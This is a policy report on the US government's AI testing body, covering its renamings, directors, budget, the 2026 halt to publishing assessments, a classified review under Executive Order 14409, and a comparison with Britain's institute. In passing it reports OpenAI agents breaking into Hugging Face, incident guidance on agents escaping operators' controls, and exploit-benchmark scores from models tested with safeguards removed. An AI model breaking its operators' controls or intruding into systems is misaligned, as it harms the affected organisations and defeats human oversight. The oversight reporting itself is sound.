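The institute survived a change of party in the White House and still tests AI models, but it now has its third name and no permanent director. It is an evaluation body, a government unit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually without power to forbid their release. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as a small unit of NIST, and it remains one. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in fall 2026. Lewis's findings on American agencies would have put it at high risk, because no law created it and an unfriendly president took office before it was 15 months old.

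### The institute began without a law of its own

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later, the Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced that NIST would set up the institute to carry out duties the order had given the department. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for telling whether a person or a machine made content. It would also provide test environments for outside researchers and work with similar institutes abroad. NIST invited companies and researchers to join a consortium that would develop ways to measure AI systems' "safety and trustworthiness."

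Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She later made Paul Christiano the head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The institute opened a base in the San Francisco area to recruit more specialists, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

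The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements were not legally binding. A company could therefore withdraw, and the institute could not stop a release whatever it found.

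In November 2024 the institute also began leading the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of federal agencies. Its first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They agreed to share expertise and run joint tests on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This gave several security agencies a stake in the institute's work two months before Biden left office.

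### It outlived the order behind it

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. On January 23, he signed an order calling for an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*. The revocation canceled the instructions the institute had been created to carry out, but it did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside an existing agency and could keep running.

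The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris in February, and Kelly resigned that month. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute then narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency. It also reported that both Republicans and Democrats had considered the institute important. This may help explain why the administration kept it.

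The title of that May 2025 article shows that officials first planned a name that kept the word "safety." An early draft of the announcement gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Within weeks, officials had removed "safety" from the name and given the international work a different purpose.

### Lutnick said the old standards had limited innovators

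Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on June 3, 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. In the same statement, which CIO Dive also quotes, he said the department would keep looking for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign AI systems.

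Lutnick's complaint does not fit the institute's record well. The institute's agreements were voluntary and it had no power to regulate, so it could hardly have limited a company that did not want its advice. The complaint makes more sense as criticism of the Biden administration's general approach to AI. It does show that the Trump administration had political reasons for renaming this particular body.

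Official descriptions of the change differ. The House Science Committee (2026) says Lutnick "restructured" the institute and its responsibilities. NIST added a note to its old press releases saying that Lutnick had "re-established" it, but NIST (2025) said in slides that the center would "continue to operate within NIST." Under Lewis's rule, the change was not a death, because the institute kept its location and many of its functions.

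### The new task list kept the testing and changed the purpose

The table compares the tasks Commerce announced for the institute in 2023 and 2024 with those Lutnick gave CAISI. The center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the fullest version of the newer list.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
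|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes, for a wide range of safety risks | Yes, with a focus on "demonstrable" national security risks |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance and standards | For safety, security and testing | Mainly for security, plus help with voluntary standards |
| Joint work with other agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
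| Test environments for outside researchers | Yes | Not listed |
| Assessing rival countries' AI | Not listed | Yes, including a search for hidden backdoors |
| Work abroad | Align methods with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
| Serving as industry's main contact in government | Not listed | Yes |

CAISI continued to get access to companies' models and test them, which is the defining work of an evaluation body. Its international role changed the most. The institute had been supposed to agree on methods with its foreign counterparts, while CAISI was also supposed to defend American companies against other governments' rules.

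The focus on "demonstrable risks" is harder to interpret. The list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, all of which the institute already covered. The wording could discourage research on dangers that no current model has shown, but "such as" leaves the center free to study risks beyond these three. The two missing tasks may also have continued elsewhere in NIST, whose Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI programs.

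The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more to do. It recommended that CAISI work with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to evaluate national security risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also recommended that the center help industry prepare its computer security response teams for incidents involving AI. The plan gave the center no power over companies, but it committed the administration to testing frontier models. That commitment came only seven weeks after Lutnick had promised to free innovators from the old standards.

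A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five areas of focus for CAISI:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to use American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping people deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Three of the five concern trade and competition, and none mentions finding dangerous abilities in American models. The center was doing that work anyway, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

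The consortium, which NIST had created as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, changed in a similar way. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the Action Plan referred to it as the NIST AI Consortium and called for it to help develop new measurements that would promote AI. In 2026, NIST said the consortium would concentrate on innovation and adoption. But NIST gave all six task groups some part of AI measurement and evaluation, so the members' technical work may have changed less than their official purpose.

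### The White House removed one director, and the next resigned

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, says the White House removed Burns after four days and that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall then took over.

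On May 5, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the 2024 agreements, they let the government test models before and after release. They also allow testing on classified systems and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got around them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

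The TRAINS Taskforce, which Biden's officials had started, had also grown. By May, 16 months into Trump's term, it included people from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without saying why. The removal is not evidence that the agreements ended. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration.

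Fall's center had little say in the most important decisions of that period. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president. In June, the administration also stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

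Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center has therefore had at least four heads since February 2024, three of them since April 2026. But Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after Raimondo appointed him.

### The second renaming applied to the whole government

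CAISI became CAISSI in fall 2026 because Trump ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence," which had little to do with the center itself. Agencies began changing their documents and computer systems. Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that top NASA officials pressed staff to move faster. The Pentagon also had to adapt. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

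The second renaming appears to have changed little at the center. In 2025, NIST said CAISI would help with testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems." The mission statement on the current page is the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI," and the tasks listed below it match those Lutnick assigned in 2025.

Projects continued under the new name. In late October, Scale AI partnered with the center to publish DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The center has also published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing, a subject close to what the Action Plan had requested. It is asking for comments until February 22, 2027, on draft advice about measuring "uplift," the extra ability a person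 gains from using AI.

The two renamings had different causes. Lutnick renamed one body and criticized the policy behind it, whereas the 2026 order replaced a word across the government. Lutnick's renaming is better evidence of a change in purpose because it came with a revised task list, although the company agreements, the taskforce and at least one senior scientist carried over. The 2026 renaming came during disruption that had mostly started earlier. Burns and Fall had left and the reports had stopped before anyone used the name CAISSI.

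### Who runs the center now?

Raman leads both NIST and the center, so the formal reporting line is simple. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, said that NIST's head was still the center's acting director. In early December, NIST was still issuing the center's draft guidance as its own.

In practice, the White House has a growing role. In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time the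 White House removed Burns.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said that people at the center "recently were asked to informally report" to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, though apparently different ones. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, while the Associated Press spoke to former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. Together, the accounts are good evidence that senior staff now take direction from the White House, but weaker evidence that anyone has formally changed jobs.

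The administration has already replaced one of the two White House supervisors. On November 19, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was named to succeed Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Davies needs the Senate's approval. Until then, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to run the cyber office as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton also coordinates the administration's AI policy.

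If the arrangement applies to whoever runs the cyber office, some of the center's staff now answer to both Kratsios and the head of the intelligence agencies. If it depended on Cairncross personally, they may answer only to Kratsios. An informal arrangement can change this quickly because it doesn't require amending a law or regulation.

### $10 million or $15 million?

Congress provided $1.85 billion for NIST for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Associated Press also gives the $10 million figure. The center therefore gets about 18 percent of the $55 million and about half of one percent of NIST's total.

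Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it adds $5 million from a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government, lent the center $10 million, spread evenly over two years.

The loan probably dates from the Biden administration. In July 2024, GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described an award that would "build the foundation" of the AI Safety Institute. The fund gave the Commerce and Energy departments a total of $13.8 million, including $3.8 million for Energy, according to Potomac Officers Club's *TMF Invests in Nuclear Upgrades, AI Safety Standards Development*. That leaves $10 million for Commerce, the same amount as the loan. If the loan is that award, money meant for Biden's institute still made up a third of the center's funds in 2026.

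The loan's stated purpose also fits the center's current work. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* says NIST was to develop good practices for managing risk and evaluate models for abilities people could use for good or harm. When the loan runs out, the center's funding will fall by a third unless Congress or another source replaces the money. Lawmakers have proposed funding increases and bills to give the center a legal basis.

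The two totals also explain why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press says the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the center's funding, which would be almost $90 million if the center has $15 million.

Staff numbers are less clear than the budget. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the center but gives no headcount for either. The Associated Press calls the center "tiny" and says it has lost staff. Its $15 million has to cover salaries, computing and everything else, so it cannot be large. A few resignations could remove much of its expertise even if its budget did not change.

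### Has the center kept its purpose, lost it or gained influence?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the change to CAISI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." The group also said that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI had begun during Trump's first term. It wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, so it had a reason to present the center as bipartisan. But the later agreements and evaluations mostly support Carson's claim of continuity when it comes to testing.

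Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. The March 2026 list of focus areas supports this. Carson and Carvao both wrote within about a month of the change, too early to see what the center would do. They also addressed different questions, and the center could keep running the same kinds of tests even if its leaders wanted the results for a different reason.

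Transformer argued in July 2026 that nobody was threatening the center but that the administration had "sidelined" it. The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 are the best evidence that it had. But part of the problem predates the Trump administration. No law requires companies or other agencies to listen to the center, and none required them to listen to the AI Safety Institute. The government never decided to restrict a leading American model while the institute existed, so it is hard to say whether Biden's officials would have given the institute more weight.

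The Associated Press reports that some critics fear the White House, in its new role, will politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

Both could turn out to be right. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. That would address Transformer's complaint that the center's evaluations had little effect. But officials who need the White House's attention may be more reluctant to report unwelcome findings. The extra money had not arrived by November, when the center's appropriation was still $10 million.

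The critics may also overestimate how independent the center has been. It has always been part of a department whose secretary the president can fire, though the Associated Press calls it an "independent division." The White House removed Burns and the administration stopped the center's reports months before anyone mentioned moving staff. The October plan would mainly bring White House officials into the center's daily work, where they could influence what it tests and how it words its findings.

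## How much of the US center's work can the public still see?

The public can still read the center's technical guidance and its assessments of Chinese AI models. The center also tests American frontier models, but it seems to have published no separate assessment of one since late 2024, well before the White House told it in June 2026 to stop publishing. That month, President Trump also ordered a second, classified system for testing models, and officials have since refused to release the rules for the accompanying review.

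### What order 14409 created

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had to consult White House officials and NIST's director, but the order does not mention the center. The process also does not cover biological or chemical weapons, which the center tests for, so it could replace only part of the center's work.

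The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based partly on the measurements, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The order is less clear about who decides what to share. It calls for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention the public. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate. But the sentence that gives the director the final word refers to "such a determination," which more naturally means the decision about covered models. On that reading, the order does not make anyone in particular responsible for sharing.

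The order also called for a voluntary review before release. A developer can ask the government whether a new model is covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," organizations that get early access to strengthen their defenses. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft also left the Commerce Department, the center's parent, out of the consultations.

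The order does not authorize any licensing requirement. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which led to the worldwide suspension of both models within 90 minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the review's rules. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Other developers may have concluded that it was safer to volunteer.

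The White House said it had finished the review framework by the August deadline but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it excludes open models, which anyone can download (*Scoop*, 2026).

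### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story and names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center could still test models and share results inside the government.

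The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor explained the pause, saying only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort."

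The order's last fixed deadline was August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the pause was meant to last only while agencies carried out the order, it should have ended that month.

### What the center published before and after

The table lists the model assessments that can be identified from before the pause, and the main publications since.

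| Date | Publication | Whose model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK institute | Anthropic, American |
| December 2024 | Test of o1 with the UK institute | OpenAI, American |
| September 30, 2025 | Assessment of three DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, Chinese |
| Late 2025 | Assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, Chinese |
| May 1, 2026 | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, Chinese |
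| *June 9, 2026* | *Wall Street Journal reports the pause* | |
| July 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, Chinese |
| July 23, 2026 | Test of Kimi K3 with the UK institute | Moonshot AI, Chinese |
| Late August to October 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, Chinese |
| October 2026 | Incident guidance with the NSA and CISA | None |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft on measuring uplift | None |

The date for the GLM-5.3 assessment is an estimate, because NIST's list of the center's output doesn't give one. The list does mention the public release of the model's weights, which Z.ai had planned for late August, and it places the assessment before the October guidance.

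The center published at least three assessments of Chinese models in the months after the pause began, as many as in the whole year before it. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research."

One possible reason for the exception is that every Chinese model in the table is open, and the White House framework excludes open models. But the center published two of these assessments in July, before officials had finished the framework. Another possible reason is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned the center in 2025 to assess rival countries' AI.

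NIST's list shows no separate assessment of an American frontier model after June. One may have been published elsewhere, since the list also omits CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is on another NIST page. But a report on a leading American model would have attracted attention, and in November the Associated Press was still describing the center as silent.

### American models as yardsticks

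The center still publishes some test results for American models, because it uses them for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in percent:

| Model | Attacking a browser engine | Security puzzles | Rewriting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
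| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |

The browser test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome and gives a model credit for each step toward a working attack. The center ran the three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. The public cannot get those versions, so outsiders could not have produced these numbers.

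*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reveals less about American models. Its text gives averages for the "most cyber-capable" ones without naming them. In a simulated attack on a company network, these models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Such comparisons show roughly how dangerous an American model could be without its safeguards. They omit details that a full assessment might include, such as the weaknesses the center found before release, what it told the company, and whether the company fixed them.

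### Most of the 40 evaluations were never public

Most of the center's more than 40 completed evaluations were never public, although The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes them as a "public track record." The table's five reports from before the pause cover seven models. Even if the center counted each model as a separate evaluation, more than four-fifths stayed private.

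The public share could be somewhat larger, because the count may include models the center used for comparison. For its 2025 DeepSeek report, for example, the center also tested four American models, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's list may also omit some reports.

The center was keeping most results on American models private long before anyone ordered it to. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The two 2024 tests of American models took place under the Biden administration. After Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, every separate assessment that can be identified concerned a Chinese model. The 2026 pause made it mandatory to keep results on American models private, just after the center had signed agreements with three more American companies.

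### Methods are still public

The October guidance deals with AI agents that break their operators' controls without anyone telling them to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents, limiting their network access and preserving evidence. The last two are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies put no restrictions on who could read or pass on the document, so at least some of the center's work with the NSA is public.

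NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment, so outsiders can help shape how the government measures uplift. But they may never see what the center finds when it applies the method to an American model.

### Pressure to publish

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." He sent copies to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the NSA's director, among others. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and argued that it and the center should work together. He also argued that public findings help independent researchers and keep American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

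The letter cites two of the center's reports, both on DeepSeek. Three weeks after the letter, the center released its GLM-5.2 report, which met the part of Budd's request that concerned China. The letter may not have caused the release, as the center had completed the assessment on July 8 (CAISI, 2026).

In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The Associated Press did not name the lawmakers or report a reply. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests the company's models.

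On August 7, the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws. It sued for the framework on September 1, arguing that it wanted no classified material. The complaint quotes an unnamed White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

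The government's first reply was fast but revealed little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government sent 132 pages in mid-September. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

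On October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31, and another is a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

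The government gave several reasons, including national security, confidential business information and legal advice. The national security exemption applies to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's August statement, unless the government classified the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons as of early November.

The emails listed in the index run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already clearing trusted partners before they finished the framework, and the process was in use afterward. But even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not release the center's test results, because the lawsuit concerns the rules for the review and does not name NIST.

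### The arguments for and against secrecy

A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which model to use and which tasks it does well. The danger is greater if the report describes a flaw in the safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. Companies also give the center unreleased models, and competitors would like to know what those models can do. A company that expected embarrassing publicity could withdraw from testing, and the government would know less about its models.

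The trusted partners also have reason to want privacy. The government took their names from confidential customer lists, and a public list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help spies choose targets.

But people outside the government can't correct mistakes in results they have never seen. When the center publishes its methods and scores, readers can notice problems. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the July report but 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3. A change in the test setup may explain the difference, and outside researchers can ask whether it does.

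Buyers also lose an independent check on companies' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two of Anthropic's newest models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center tested GLM-5.2 on software tasks that could not have been in its training data and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. But a hospital or bank choosing between two American models gets no comparable report from the center about their makers' claims.

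After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But Protect Democracy argues that researchers now working on safeguards cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. Companies that officials did not brief may decide not to take part in the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

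Some critics of the secrecy want stronger rules and others want fewer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the review a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

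The center's own reports weaken the case for withholding everything about American models. In July it published the scores of named American models on attack tests, but not the attacks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks in ten tests, although anyone can download that model and remove its remaining safeguards. A report on an open model gives little away because outsiders can test the model themselves, but the same is true of many tests of released American models. The case for secrecy is much stronger for unreleased models, unfixed weaknesses and the names of trusted partners than for the framework's seven pages of rules.

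### The five opacity tests

The five questions about opacity have different answers for the center and for the White House's new system. The table gives the answers as of early December 2026.

| Question | The center | Classified testing and pre-release review |
|---|---|---|
| Is its existence public? | Yes | Yes |
| Is its budget public? | Yes | No |
| Are its results published? | Chinese models only | No |
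| Does it answer legislators and information requests? | No known reply to the August questions | No, all 30 records withheld |
| Can outsiders check its work? | Partly, for Chinese models | No |

The center's answers would have been much the same in May 2026, except for the fourth. Outsiders can download the Chinese models and run the public tests on them, though the center keeps some of its other tests private. Most of the center's work on American models can't be checked by outsiders in this way.

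The public can confirm only that the new system exists, much as with the research that survived Total Information Awareness. No public budget shows its cost. The order relies on money Congress had already provided, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for some of the new work. If officials rely more on classified tests and less on the center's, the public will see a smaller share of the government's testing, even if the center keeps publishing as much.

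### How 2026 compares with 2003

When Congress ended Total Information Awareness in 2003, it used a classified annex to describe the research that could continue, so outsiders could not tell which tools it had permitted. Under Order 14409, officials have again kept the most important details from the public. As of 2026, outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be before the government considers it covered.

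The NSA gained a role both times. An office at its headquarters took over DARPA's projects, and Trump later gave the NSA's director the decision on covered models. Some less sensitive work also stayed public, such as DARPA's research on translation and the center's guidance and reports on Chinese models.

But Trump's order is more open than the 2003 law about who does the secret work. It publicly names the agencies that run the classified testing and states what the testing measures and when it was due. The 2003 law described the permitted research in a single phrase and did not name an agency to run it. Congress also closed the office that ran Total Information Awareness, while the center still has its own appropriation, staff and agreements with companies.

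But Congress knew more in 2003, because it wrote the annex and its members could read it. The White House wrote the 2026 framework, and according to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen the rules by September.

The motives also differed. Congress acted in 2003 because of a backlash against the program, and secrecy was a side effect of letting part of it survive. Hostility to Biden's AI policy helps explain why Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, but it explains the pause less well, because the center kept publishing assessments for another year. The pause came after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials, while agencies were competing over who would test such models and the administration was trying to do more testing.

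Officials could also reverse the 2026 decision more easily than DARPA could have restarted Total Information Awareness, which would have required a new law. Order 14409 does not forbid the center from publishing, so officials could lift the pause with another instruction.

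## Have AI institutes in other countries fared better?

The British institute has fared better than the US center so far. It has several times the center's funding, publishes test results for named American models, and belongs to the department that supports the prime minister. But no law protects it, and it depends on American companies for the models it tests. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to hold new models back. Labour and the Conservatives have both supported the institute, so it has never faced a British government that opposed it. The institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are also young. Of all these bodies, only the European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers over developers.

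### Labour kept what the Conservatives had founded

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Labour also planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. In a September 2026 letter posted by UK Parliament, the chair of the House of Commons science committee was still asking the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were enough. The institute still has no law establishing it and no power to regulate.

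A prime minister can therefore move the institute without new legislation. Andy Burnham did so in July 2026, the month he took office. He broke up the science and technology department, which had housed the institute, and moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He kept the institute but canceled another inherited project, his predecessor's digital identity plan, the same month.

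The transfer brought the institute closer to the prime minister. A minister told the House of Lords that it would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had already been advising the prime minister on AI. In September, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI when the Conservatives founded the institute, another sign that both parties support it.

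The government is also spending more on the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October. The Treasury gave this as a single sum, not a yearly amount, but it is more than the institute's annual budget, which the comparisons by ABC News and Transformer imply is about $80 million to $90 million. Those two sources disagree mainly about the US center's funding.

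### The new name came with a narrower remit

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech." His department would handle those through other programs, including one that supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

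The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It gained a team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He still included the more speculative dangers, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

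Officials played down the change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). In a statement to Parliament, Kyle described the team's priorities as the ones it had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That is only partly right, because at the launch in 2023 the government had said the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" about the new direction, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

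Burnham broke up the department 17 months after Kyle made it responsible for bias. The government's fact sheet listed which bodies would take over AI strategy, online safety and disinformation, but did not mention bias in AI systems. The AI Security Institute did continue some of its own research on AI's social effects. It studied how AI models persuade people, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether they disclose that they are AI when users ask.

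Kyle may have had Washington in mind. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments should be less cautious about AI, and Fortune wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note." But Kyle praised the institute's staff and did not attack its past work. Howard Lutnick, by contrast, complained about censorship and regulation when he renamed the US center four months later.

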